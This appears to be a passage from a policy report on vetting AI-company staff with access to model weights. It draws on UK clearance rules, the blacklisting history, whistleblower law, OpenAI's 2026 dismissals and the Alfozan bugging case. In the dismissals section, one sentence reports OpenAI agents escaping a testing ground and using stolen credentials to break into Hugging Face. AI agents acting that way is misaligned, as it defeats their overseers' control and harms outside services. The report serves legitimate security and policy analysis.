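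Both American statutes make exceptions for requirements that the government imposes. An employer may discriminate by citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Title VII allows an employer to reject someone who has not met a security requirement that the government has imposed on the job under a statute or executive order. A company's own worry about espionage, however well founded, satisfies neither exception. The deemed-export rule does not give the company a general excuse either, because permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum need no licence under that rule, so it provides no grounds for rejecting them.

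A private developer in either country can therefore ask about conduct and contacts with some confidence, if it asks everyone in the same role and can explain why the answers matter. It takes a serious legal risk if it uses a list of nationalities that no government has told it to use.

### A researcher with family abroad

Suppose a developer in London wants to give weight access to a researcher who moved to Britain four years ago. Her parents and brother still live in her home country, where the security services coerce citizens living abroad into cooperating by threatening their relatives. She has done nothing wrong, and nobody has approached her.

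She passes the baseline check easily because it covers only three years of employment. If the post required SC, she would be about a year short of the usual residence period. Officials could still consider her, but they would find few British records from before her arrival. They could also clear her with conditions, since the official *SC guidance pack for applicants* lists clearance with restrictions and clearance with an interim review among the possible outcomes. The review usually takes place 18 months to two years later and looks only at the area of risk. An interim review would suit her case well because the missing evidence would accumulate while she worked. She would probably have to wait before she could get DV.

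On the facts so far, the criterion about links gives no reason to refuse her. A hostile service might threaten her parents, but that does not connect her with the service. If her brother worked for it, she would have a connection in the policy's sense, though officials would still need to ask how close she is to him and what he does there.

A developer that screened by nationality would turn her down without asking any of this, and would probably break the Equality Act. It would also give access to her colleague, who poses the same danger to the weights but took British citizenship last year. The colleague comes from the same town and has parents living under the same police.

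A contacts test could also go wrong if the company applied it mechanically. She flies home every summer and rings her mother on Sundays, which counts as regular travel and continuing contact with nationals. A sensible reviewer would record both, then ask whether she has business interests there, whether a state body has paid for her studies or travel, and whether any official has asked about her work, since the answers might distinguish her from thousands of other emigrants. If the answers are no, the remaining risk is that somebody will threaten her family in future. The company can learn very little about that risk from her character, because a loyal and honest person may give way when her parents are in danger.

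The company can still set up its systems so that she cannot copy the weights without a second person's approval, which makes putting pressure on her family less useful. It can also give her someone to tell in confidence if an official turns up at her parents' door, and promise that she will not lose her job for reporting it. Without that promise she would have good reason to keep quiet. In a year she will meet the usual residence requirement for SC and vetting officials will have more to look at, but her parents will still live where they could be pressured.

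## Subversion, belief and dissent inside a company

An employee may copy or damage model weights because she believes in a cause, even if she has no ties to a foreign state and nobody is threatening her family. UK vetting covers hostile causes mainly through subversion, one of the threats that the ground about links is meant to address. British companies have screened their own workers for subversion before, and a developer should know what happened before it does the same.

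### The statutory definition

The Cabinet Office's wording on subversion comes from the Security Service Act 1989, which first gave MI5 a basis in statute. Section 1(2) tasks MI5 with protecting national security, in particular against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, the activities of foreign agents, and "actions intended to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy by political, industrial or violent means". Ministers had used similar wording since the 1970s, but their version also required the activities to threaten the safety or well-being of the state. The nearest equivalent in the Act is the general requirement of a threat to national security.

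Parts of this definition are quite strict. A person must act, so holding an opinion is not enough, and must intend the result, so a strike that happens to bring down a minister does not count. The target must be parliamentary democracy itself, not just the government of the day. But "undermine" is much vaguer than "overthrow", and political and industrial means include speeches, leaflets and strikes, which are ordinary in a democracy. Hansard (1989) records an MP accepting that MI5 should deal with political violence but asking what the government meant by including "political" means.

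Subversion is defined by the person's aim, espionage mainly by who receives the information, and sabotage by the damage. An engineer who plants a hidden fault in a model has sabotaged it, whether she is a revolutionary or has fallen out with her manager. Protesters want to change an institution's decision, and some break the law to do it, but few want to abolish the institution. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing to somebody who can put it right, and so relies on the courts, regulators and politicians that a subversive wants to remove.

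### Political vetting by the state

Modern political vetting in Britain began in March 1948, when Prime Minister Clement Attlee told the Commons that the government would keep Communists, fascists and their associates out of work vital to the security of the state. Under this "purge procedure", departments acted on what MI5 already had in its files. A civil servant could put his case to three advisers, though he often did not see the evidence against him. Departments moved many people to less sensitive work instead of dismissing them.

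The procedure could only catch people with something incriminating on file. In early 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, confessed to passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. He acted out of communist conviction, and MI5 had cleared him several times. Partly in response, the government introduced positive vetting from 1951. Anyone being vetted now had to fill in a questionnaire, and investigators interviewed people who knew them. Developed Vetting descends from this system.

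Officials' idea of a subversive also grew wider. Under Margaret Thatcher, the government kept a list of supposedly subversive civil servants, according to PoliticsHome's *Margaret Thatcher's government secretly blacklisted 'subversive' civil servants, files reveal*. The list included 733 people identified as Trotskyists, 607 as communists and 45 as fascists, along with 35 in a mixed group of anarchists, "racial extremists" and Welsh or Scottish nationalists. Most Welsh and Scottish nationalists want to leave the United Kingdom by winning votes, which is hard to reconcile with a definition of subversion as overthrowing parliamentary democracy.

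MI5 secretly checked staff at the BBC as well, from the 1930s until the 1980s. An official in Room 105 of Broadcasting House handled the names, and personnel staff stamped a symbol like a Christmas tree on the files of people whose checks had raised concerns. Those who lost a job or promotion rarely learned why. After *The Observer* exposed the practice in August 1985, the BBC limited vetting to a few senior posts, the World Service and staff who would broadcast in a nuclear war.

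Few of these journalists and directors handled state secrets. MI5 and the BBC worried about their influence over the public, and someone could make the same argument today about the engineers who shape a popular model's answers. But that argument would also justify political checks on anyone whose work reaches a large audience.

### Private blacklists

Private employers ran political checks of their own. The Economic League dated from 1919, and its members wanted to fight what they saw as subversion and opposition to free enterprise, according to *Blacklisting in Employment* (2013), an interim report by MPs on the Scottish Affairs Committee. By the 1980s the League had more than 2,000 subscribing companies and files on at least 30,000 people, according to Statewatch's *Economic League disbanded*. The files covered Labour MPs and people who had complained about government policy in letters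 to their local newspaper.

An MP told the Commons that the League did not publish the names of its subscribers (Hansard, 1988). It also kept its records on paper because data protection law at the time applied only to electronic ones. Officials from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, told MPs that they had therefore been unable to act (Scottish Affairs Committee, *Minutes of Evidence*).

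After press coverage and a parliamentary inquiry, the League disbanded in 1993. A group of construction companies then paid £10,000 for its files on building workers and set up the Consulting Association to manage them, under Ian Kerr, a former League employee. Some companies disliked the political entries in the files. Cullum McAlpine, the association's first chairman, told the MPs that Kerr had persuaded these companies by promising to edit the files.

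A company that was hiring would fax Kerr a list of names and pay up to £2.20 for each. Kerr looked them up in a card index and telephoned the personnel department. If he had a card on somebody, he told the personnel clerk only that the list was clear except for that name, and read the card to a senior manager instead. Kerr said that he merely passed on information and that the companies made the decisions. The Scottish Affairs Committee called this evasive. Skanska, one of the companies, estimated from old invoices that it and its predecessors had made about 66,000 checks.

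Extracts from the cards, annexed to the Scottish Affairs Committee's *Blacklisting in Employment*, show what companies meant by a troublemaker. Some record suspected Communist Party membership, or that a man had sold a socialist newspaper. Many more concern union posts, strikes and claims for unpaid wages. One worker "showed signs of militancy over safety", and another had reported health and safety problems to the site manager. Some entries are guesses about whether two people were related. One manager said a worker was among his best, and the company that had turned the man down decided only to "note and monitor".

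A whistleblower had described the blacklist to an employment tribunal years before it was widely known. The tribunal accepted that blacklisting took place, but no action followed, according to The Independent's *Finding the blacklist*, by the journalist who later exposed the blacklist. After *The Guardian* published the journalist's article in June 2008, ICO investigators traced Kerr through phone records and searched his office in Droitwich in February 2009. They found details of 3,213 construction workers, according to the UK Parliament's *MPs call for evidence on blacklisting in employment* (2012). More than 40 companies had used the files.

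The court fined Kerr £5,000 for breaking data protection law, and McAlpine's company paid the fine. About 2,400 people rang the ICO to ask whether they were on the list, and it positively identified 198 of them. Hemmings's *Every Man a Capitalist* describes a January 2013 Commons debate about allegations that the police and security services had supplied some of the information. In 2018 the Metropolitan Police accepted that its Special Branch officers had done so.

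The government banned such lists with regulations that came into force on 2 March 2010, according to theHRDIRECTOR's *Regulations in force outlawing union blacklisting*. *The Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010* (2010) forbids anyone to compile, use, sell or supply a list of union members or activists meant to help employers discriminate against them. Workers can claim at a tribunal if an employer refuses to hire them, dismisses them or treats them badly because of such a list. The ban does not cover lists based only on political opinion, and the League kept many of those.

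The construction companies were worried at first because a national strike in the early 1970s had cost them a lot of money. But managers added workers who had caused them difficulty to the list, and nobody had a reason to take a name off. An AI industry blacklist could do even more damage to the people on it. Only a few companies train frontier models and they hire from one another, so a researcher on a shared list might find no work in her field.

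### The argument against borrowing the criterion

The history shows that companies have misused the criterion, but a careful developer might hope to do better. There is also an argument that even an honest company could not apply it properly:

1. The criterion protects a constitutional order. People can change their laws and rulers peacefully through Parliament, and someone who destroyed it would take that ability away from everyone.
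2. A company is not a constitutional order. Employees do not elect its managers, and they owe it work, honesty and confidentiality, but no political allegiance.
3. A company that borrows the criterion must therefore either keep parliamentary democracy as the thing it protects, or substitute itself.
4. If it keeps parliamentary democracy, the criterion tells it very little about how somebody will treat model weights.
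5. If it substitutes itself, "undermining" comes to mean opposing management. A strike is an industrial means of doing that, and a petition or a meeting with a politician is a political one.

A company should therefore leave this criterion out. The fourth premise is the easiest to attack, because somebody who wanted to bring down an elected government might well want a frontier model to help with propaganda, cyberattacks or a coup. That threat would be serious, but MI5 would hold most of the evidence for it, and an employer guessing from somebody's reading or friends would repeat the League's mistakes. If MI5 had good evidence of such a plan, the developer would have more pressing reasons than a vetting criterion to remove the person.

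The more power a company has, the more the public needs employees who are willing to object to what it does. A few AI developers may come to have so much power over public life that an attack on one of them is close to an attack on the state. Someone might challenge the second premise on those grounds, but such power seems a poor reason to demand loyalty to a developer's managers.

### An insider who acts on principle

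Defenders of a belief test can accept all of this and still point out that checks for foreign links, debts and lies leave a dangerous gap. An engineer who thinks that no company should control such a powerful technology might publish the weights so that everyone can have them. Another who thinks the model is a danger to humanity might corrupt it. Both would pass the checks if they had no foreign links or debts and had always been honest.

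Insiders who act on belief have done enormous damage elsewhere. Klaus Fuchs took almost no money for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden both held US security clearances when they took large numbers of classified files, and both said they acted because the public ought to know what the files contained. A release of model weights would be at least as hard to undo as these leaks.

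Beliefs nonetheless predict such acts very badly. The Communist Party of Great Britain had roughly 40,000 members in the late 1940s, and only a handful of them spied. Snowden's views on privacy and surveillance were common among people who worked with computers. At an AI developer, the convictions that might lead someone to interfere with the weights are also common among the people the company most wants to hire, since many safety researchers chose their job because they worry about dangerous AI. If a developer excluded everyone who found its work alarming, it would lose much of its safety team and still employ engineers with convictions it hadn't thought to ask about.

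A better test is what the person intends to do. The employer could ask everyone due to get weight access whether they would ever copy, alter or release the weights without permission, and what they would do if they thought the company was acting dangerously. A determined liar will give the expected answer. An honest, thoughtful researcher may say that she can imagine an extreme case, such as an imminent catastrophe, in which she would break the rules, and an employer that punished this answer would be selecting for people who hide their doubts. The second question is more useful, because an employee who names a manager, board member or regulator she would go to first has described a much safer plan than one who has never thought about it.

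A rule that two people must approve any copying or alteration of the weights works equally well against idealists and thieves, without anyone having to find out what they believe.

### Four employees

The first of four invented employees organises a trade union at a developer and is preparing a strike over working hours. The strike might delay a new model by weeks, and management considers him its most disruptive employee. None of this shows whether he would misuse his access to the weights. His case would change if he threatened to delete files unless the company gave in, because he would then be using his access to coerce it. Without such a threat, a security file on him would look much like one of Kerr's cards.

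The second wants AI companies to pause development. She has signed a petition and speaks to politicians in her own time. Her view is not unusual. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of them worked at OpenAI. A company that treated the signatures as a warning sign would have hundreds of suspects. A pause advocate who told colleagues she meant to spoil a training run would be different, because she would have declared an intention to commit sabotage.

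The third, who says that all model weights should be public, is harder to judge. He favours the outcome that the security team is trying to prevent. But he may only mean that companies ought to publish their weights, as some already do, and plenty of respectable academics agree with him. He might also mean that he would publish them himself if the company refused. His manager can fairly ask him which he means. If he says that he would argue his case and abide by the decision, his belief alone is no reason to deny him access to the weights. If he declines to answer, the company has some grounds to withhold that access, but not to dismiss him from a job that doesn't need it.

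The fourth belongs to a group that advocates destroying data centres, which is a crime against businesses like his employer's, so the company has more than his beliefs to go on. His membership is a connection with sabotage and perhaps terrorism. The ground about links already covers both, so vetting officials would not need the idea of subversion. A developer could reasonably refuse him weight access on the same basis, but it should first find out what the group actually advocates and whether he is still a member. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to enforce an international ban by bombing a data centre that broke it. Someone who supports that proposal wants states to use force under a treaty, and has not called for private individuals to attack data centres.

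In all four cases, the useful evidence is a threat, a declared plan, an act, or support for a group that commits or promotes crimes. A security reviewer can ignore the first three employees' opinions, even if their managers detest those opinions.

### Belief, politics and union activity in law

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. The usual test comes from a 2009 case about a man who believed that people had a moral duty to limit climate change. Under this test, a belief must be genuine, serious and coherent, and concern a weighty aspect of human life. It must also be more than an opinion based on currently available information, and it must be worthy of respect in a democratic society. Courts have since held that this last condition excludes only extreme views, such as Nazism.

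There seems to be no leading case on beliefs about AI. A conviction that humans must never build machines they cannot control might well pass the test, but the view that the next model should wait six months sounds like an opinion based on present information. Advocating arson would probably fail, though the law is less settled on damage to property than on violence against people. The Act also lets employers respond, within limits, to what employees say or do about a protected belief. In a 2025 ruling on a school worker's Facebook posts, the Court of Appeal held that an employer's response to the objectionable way somebody expressed a belief must be proportionate.

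The law gives party politics less protection. In Great Britain, an employer that rejects an applicant because of her party usually breaks no law, unless her politics amount to a philosophical belief. Employees have slightly more protection, because someone dismissed for her political opinions can claim unfair dismissal without the usual minimum period of service. Union members have much stronger rights. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 forbids employers to reject applicants because they belong to a union, or to punish employees for taking part in its activities at an appropriate time, and the blacklisting regulations add further protection.

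California, where several of the largest AI developers are based, protects employees' political activity more directly. Its Labor Code forbids employers to make rules that stop employees from taking part in politics, or to influence their political activity by threatening to dismiss them. The state's Supreme Court has interpreted this to include campaigning for a cause as well as a candidate. A Californian developer that dismissed the pause advocate for lobbying would therefore take a considerable legal risk, but it could still dismiss her for taking confidential files to the meeting.

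Federal law mostly governs unions in California's private companies. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, even if they have no union, but it excludes supervisors. It would cover the strike over hours. It is less certain to cover a petition to slow down AI development, because the petition is mainly about what the company makes, and staff would have to connect it to their own working conditions.

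### Whistleblowing in law

British whistleblowing law, in the Employment Rights Act 1996, protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information shows a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, or an attempt to conceal one of these. The conditions are lightest for telling the employer, stricter for telling an official regulator, and strictest for telling the press. Outside a few sectors, the law does not protect job applicants, so a developer could reject an applicant for having reported her last employer, and she would struggle to challenge the rejection under this law.

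The Act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, and an engineer who published model weights would very probably lose protection for that reason and because the weights were not needed to report a danger. Weights are a copy of the product and, unlike a memo showing that a company ignored a danger, they show almost nothing about anybody's wrongdoing.

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell a government agency, or someone in authority over them, about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. This left a gap, because an AI developer can do something very dangerous without breaking the law. The legislature partly closed the gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

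SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response.

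The Act protects an employee only if she reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague who works on safety and has the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or independent safety organisations. The Act presumably does not cover most engineers who maintain the systems where the weights are stored, because safety risk is not their job, although they may be the first to notice that the weights are badly protected.

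### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. In July, the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

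According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that an investigation found the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

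Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, says a company representative told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak and colleagues write that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

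Wang's case is closest to an ordinary security breach. OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. The executive's messages appeared mixed in with her own. She says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

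The two accounts conflict most directly on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers write that nobody had handled an investigation like this before and that the company was working out its policies as it went along. Both sides could be partly right if written rules forbade something that managers had tolerated for years. OpenAI may also have evidence of serious leaks that it cannot publish without repeating them. The researchers deny being the source of an article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model, and say that colleagues are circulating a rumour about a board memo which the company never put to them. Nobody has publicly accused any of them of copying or altering model weights.

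The two sides have not published enough for outsiders to settle this, but the factors that UK vetting officials use would help in approaching it. If OpenAI is right that there were several violations, the repetition would count against the three. Wang says she reported promptly, which would count strongly in her favour if true. An official would also want to know what information left the company, who received it and whether a manager had approved. These questions cannot be answered from a finding that the three had lost the company's trust, because a company could equally lose trust in a leaker or a critic.

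SB 53 may give Korbak and Balesni only limited help. Both probably had safety jobs that the Act covers, but it does not protect disclosures to METR, even when the company has invited METR in. Their case would be stronger if they could show that they had told managers about a serious danger and that this contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, to a high standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

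OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a planning document on safety that he had sent to outside researchers for comment. He also said that he had earlier angered managers by warning board members that the company was not protecting its secrets, including model weights, well enough against foreign spies.

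The researchers' letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A developer could do this before the next investigation by listing what staff may share, with whom, and which manager has to approve it. An employee who then sent METR something not on the list would have broken a rule she could have read beforehand, and the company could cite that rule when it dismissed her.

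## Pressure and improper influence through personal circumstances

An employee with no hostile links or ideological motive may still hand over model weights if someone threatens her or offers her a reward. The UK vetting criterion on pressure and improper influence is meant to identify people who are vulnerable in this way. The Cabinet Office does not define improper influence, but a reasonable reading is any pressure, inducement or attachment that could lead a person to abuse their access for someone else.

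Improper influence can work in four ways. Coercion is a threat, such as to reveal a secret or hurt a relative. Financial need may lead an employee to look for a buyer for the weights before anyone approaches her. Inducement is an offer of something she wants but doesn't need, such as a large payment, a title or a better job. Attachment is loyalty to a person, a country or a cause, and it may lead her to help without any threat or payment.

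Real cases often mix coercion and payment. John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, had sex with men at a party in 1954, when this was a crime in Britain. Soviet officers photographed him and threatened to expose him. He passed them naval documents until the police arrested him in 1962. They also paid him, and by the time of his arrest he was living well beyond his salary. He started spying because he was coerced, and the money probably made it easier to continue.

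A reviewer still needs to distinguish the four, because the evidence for each comes from a different source. Financial need shows up in lenders' records, while a job offer usually appears only in messages between the employee and the person recruiting her.

### Secrets and blackmail

UK officials may count personal circumstances against someone only if those circumstances create a vulnerability or may lead to breaches, so an affair, an illness or an unusual private life does not count in itself. The Cabinet Office also says that assessors must not let personal or cultural bias affect their judgement. It says vulnerability can be indirect, which presumably covers a threat to someone the applicant loves.

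A blackmailer needs a fact that the victim wants to hide from someone. Suppose two engineers are each having an affair, and only one has told her husband. A blackmailer can threaten only the engineer who has kept the affair secret.

British officials took a long time to apply this reasoning consistently. For decades they refused the highest clearances to gay men and lesbians, partly because a hostile service might blackmail them. But the ban itself created much of that risk. A diplomat whose employer found out that he was gay would lose his clearance and probably his career, so he had a strong reason to keep the secret and to give in to anyone who threatened to reveal it. The government dropped the automatic bar in 1991.

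For Developed Vetting (DV), officials now ask directly about private life, and UK Security Vetting promises to treat the answers "in the strictest confidence". Disclosure is supposed to make blackmail harder. If the vetting officer already knows about an employee's affair, nobody can threaten to tell the authorities, and the employee can report a threat without confessing to anything new. The officer also works for a body that does not set the employee's pay or choose her next post. Disclosure is still a risk, since the officer can recommend refusing clearance, but officials count openness in the employee's favour.

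Disclosing a secret to a vetting officer does not remove every threat, because a blackmailer can still tell the employee's husband. The officer cannot prevent that and can only give her someone to turn to for help when it happens.

### Confiding in an employer

Private developers would find this part of vetting difficult to copy. The company sets an employee's pay, decides on her promotion and can dismiss her, and it is often the organisation from which she most wants to hide a personal problem. She also has to trust it with the information for years, through changes of manager and perhaps a dispute. If she tells the company about a drinking problem, it may bring this up months later when she complains about safety.

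Worse, the company itself could acquire the hold over its staff that a blackmailer would have had. Even if no manager threatens her, a researcher who knows that the security team has a file on her marriage may hesitate to report the company to a regulator.

Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence to look for risks among its own employees. These hires may be very good at recognising an approach by a foreign intelligence service, but a frightened employee might not confide in the team whose job is to investigate her.

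The closest thing to a remedy is an interviewer from outside the company. Occupational health doctors in Britain already work in roughly this way, telling an employer whether an employee is fit for a job and what adjustments she needs, but normally not disclosing the diagnosis. A vetting interviewer could likewise report that an employee is suitable for weight access, suitable with a particular safeguard, or unsuitable, and keep the details confidential. The contract should forbid managers to ask for the interviewer's notes or use the result in decisions about pay, and should require the interviewer to delete the notes some time after the employee's access ends. The interviewer would have to be free to report a planned crime, and should tell the employee this before the interview starts.

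This would still fall short of the government's arrangement, because the developer pays the interviewer and may stop using one who is too protective of staff. There seems to be no published test of whether employees tell such an interviewer as much as they would a government vetting officer.

How much the company needs to know about an employee's secret relationship depends on whom he is hiding it from. If he is hiding it from his wife, the danger is blackmail. The outside interviewer then needs to know only that there is a secret, roughly whom it would hurt, and what he would do if somebody threatened to reveal it, and the company doesn't need to know any of this. If he is hiding his partner from the company because she works for a rival developer or a foreign ministry, she might influence him without any threat, and the company has a legitimate interest in her job, though not in the rest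 of the relationship. A developer can therefore ask everyone with weight access whether a partner or close relative works for a competitor or a foreign government, and leave more intimate questions to the interviewer.

### Debt and unexplained money

Debt has led people to sell secrets. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, first sold information to the Soviet Union for $50,000 in 1985, when a divorce and his partner's spending had left him short of money. But millions of people struggle to pay their debts and never steal anything, so debt alone is very weak evidence that a particular person will.

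UK officials look for unpaid bills, high debts, excessive spending and poor financial judgement. At Security Check (SC) level, they first check the applicant's record with a credit reference agency, and may ask for a separate financial questionnaire if a concern remains. Every Developed Vetting (DV) applicant completes that questionnaire. Officials then assess what the applicant owns, owes, earns and spends, alone and jointly with a spouse or partner.

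Suppose an engineer who maintains the storage for a model's weights earns £250,000 a year, owes £90,000 on credit cards and personal loans, and is missing payments. A civil servant on £45,000 might never repay that sum, but the engineer could clear it in a year or two if he lived modestly, so the size of the debt is less worrying in his case. The reviewer should be more interested in why he is missing payments on such a salary. If he is supporting relatives or paying for a divorce, a repayment plan would probably settle the matter. If he is gambling, new debts will replace the old ones. He may also be paying a blackmailer.

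The company does not have to dismiss him. It can offer him free debt advice and withhold his ability to copy the weights on his own until he has a workable plan for his debts. A company loan would help sooner, but would also make him dependent on his employer.

Financial need probably matters more among lower-paid workers. A data-centre technician or an outside contractor may be able to remove a storage drive while earning a fifth of what a researcher earns. A bribe too small to interest the researcher might pay off the technician's mortgage. A developer that questions only its senior researchers about debt is asking the people for whom it is least likely to be a problem. Closely scrutinising the low-paid but not the rich would be unfair as well as ineffective.

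High pay also undermines a check that works quite well in government. Officials compare spending with income because unexplained money may be a bribe. An extra £200,000 would stand out in a civil servant's bank statements, but it would be easy to miss in the accounts of a researcher who had just sold several million pounds' worth of shares. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, so more AI staff will have sums like that. Comparing a researcher's lifestyle with her salary will reveal very little, so a developer has to ask where large amounts came from. The developer will also see less of her finances than officials would, because the law limits when a private employer may run a credit check.

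### The recording device at OpenAI

US prosecutors have alleged a case of influence at an AI developer. The defendant, Abdulrahman Alfozan, is a 35-year-old Saudi national and former OpenAI engineer. He has pleaded not guilty, according to RIA Novosti's *Подозреваемый в прослушке офиса OpenAI в США не признает себя виновным* (2026), and no jury has yet heard the evidence.

Alfozan went to the United States in 2011 to study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and later worked for SAP, Microsoft and Meta. He became a permanent resident in September 2020, according to Ifeng Technology's *揭秘被FBI逮捕的OpenAI员工* (2026), which relays reporting by *Fortune*. So OpenAI needed no deemed-export licence to show him its technology when it hired him in July 2025.

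Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff in San Francisco found an audio recorder in a USB port behind the television in an executive meeting room. The company concluded that somebody had installed it two days earlier, hidden in toilet paper, and that its contents were encrypted. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan on several dates near the room, which he was not authorised to enter.

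OpenAI's security staff then watched the room. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan went in on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. They say he left a bag unattended in another room the same day, and that security staff opened it and found his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the complaint, also reports the allegation that before 28 September he had repeatedly used a workplace tool to look up the company's building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars.

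Alfozan allegedly searched for information about people as well as rooms, using an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. The allegation comes from a court filing described in a Reuters report, which AsiaOne published as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

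FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

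The account of outside influence on Alfozan comes mainly from a memo in which prosecutors asked a judge to keep him in custody. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes frequent WhatsApp messages between him and a member of the Saudi royal family during 2025 and 2026, the latest on 5 October. The royal told him about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and wanted him to join it. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. The royal also asked when he would leave OpenAI, and Alfozan said he would stay until his stock vested.

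Investigators also found a note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September, about finding an apartment and getting a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son. After his arrest, his wife and infant son flew out on business-class tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September. If so, he must have had other ways of recording, because the recorder behind the television was installed only at the end of that month. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, also reports allegations that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

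The defence disputes much of this. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said the ticket was prepaid (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). The trip was for parental leave, which would also explain some of the items on his list. In November his lawyers wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over.

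On 24 November a magistrate judge agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. The judge cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan had been spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

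### What questions about debt and blackmail would miss

If the allegations against Alfozan are true, a reviewer who asked only about debts and guilty secrets would still have cleared him. A credit check would almost certainly have found nothing wrong. He was to put up $500,000 of the bond himself, with three old friends guaranteeing the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), and prosecutors argued against his release partly because of his "considerable resources". Nobody has publicly alleged that he was being blackmailed.

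The messages describe inducement, through a role in a new national venture, and perhaps attachment to his country. In a podcast interview in September 2026, Alfozan recalled meeting Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince, in 2016 and asking whether to go home. The prince advised young Saudis in Silicon Valley to learn at the best companies first and take their skills back later, according to Vartabedian (2026), in *OpenAI engineer arrested by FBI for allegedly bugging conference room*. Alfozan's recollection suggests that he was open to an offer that appealed to patriotism as well as ambition, but a developer would be wrong to treat it as a confession, because many emigrants have similar plans and most governments would like their engineers back.

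The UK criterion covers more than its best-known questions suggest. "Improper influence" readily includes a job offer, the Cabinet Office lists "potential conflicts of interest" among the factors officials may consider, and a DV interviewer would ask about overseas connections and influential friends. Honest answers from Alfozan would have mentioned the royal. Independent evidence of such inducements is scarce, however. Officials can check an applicant's account of their debts against lenders' records, but no agency keeps a record of job offers. A company that adopted the records checks without the interview would therefore be adopting the part of vetting that is least effective at detecting inducement.

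The case is limited as evidence, even if the prosecutors are right. None of the messages reported so far shows the royal asking for recordings or files. Alfozan may have made the recordings for his own purposes, if he made them at all. If he is acquitted, the case would show only that he discussed a job abroad with a well-connected acquaintance, which is legal and common.

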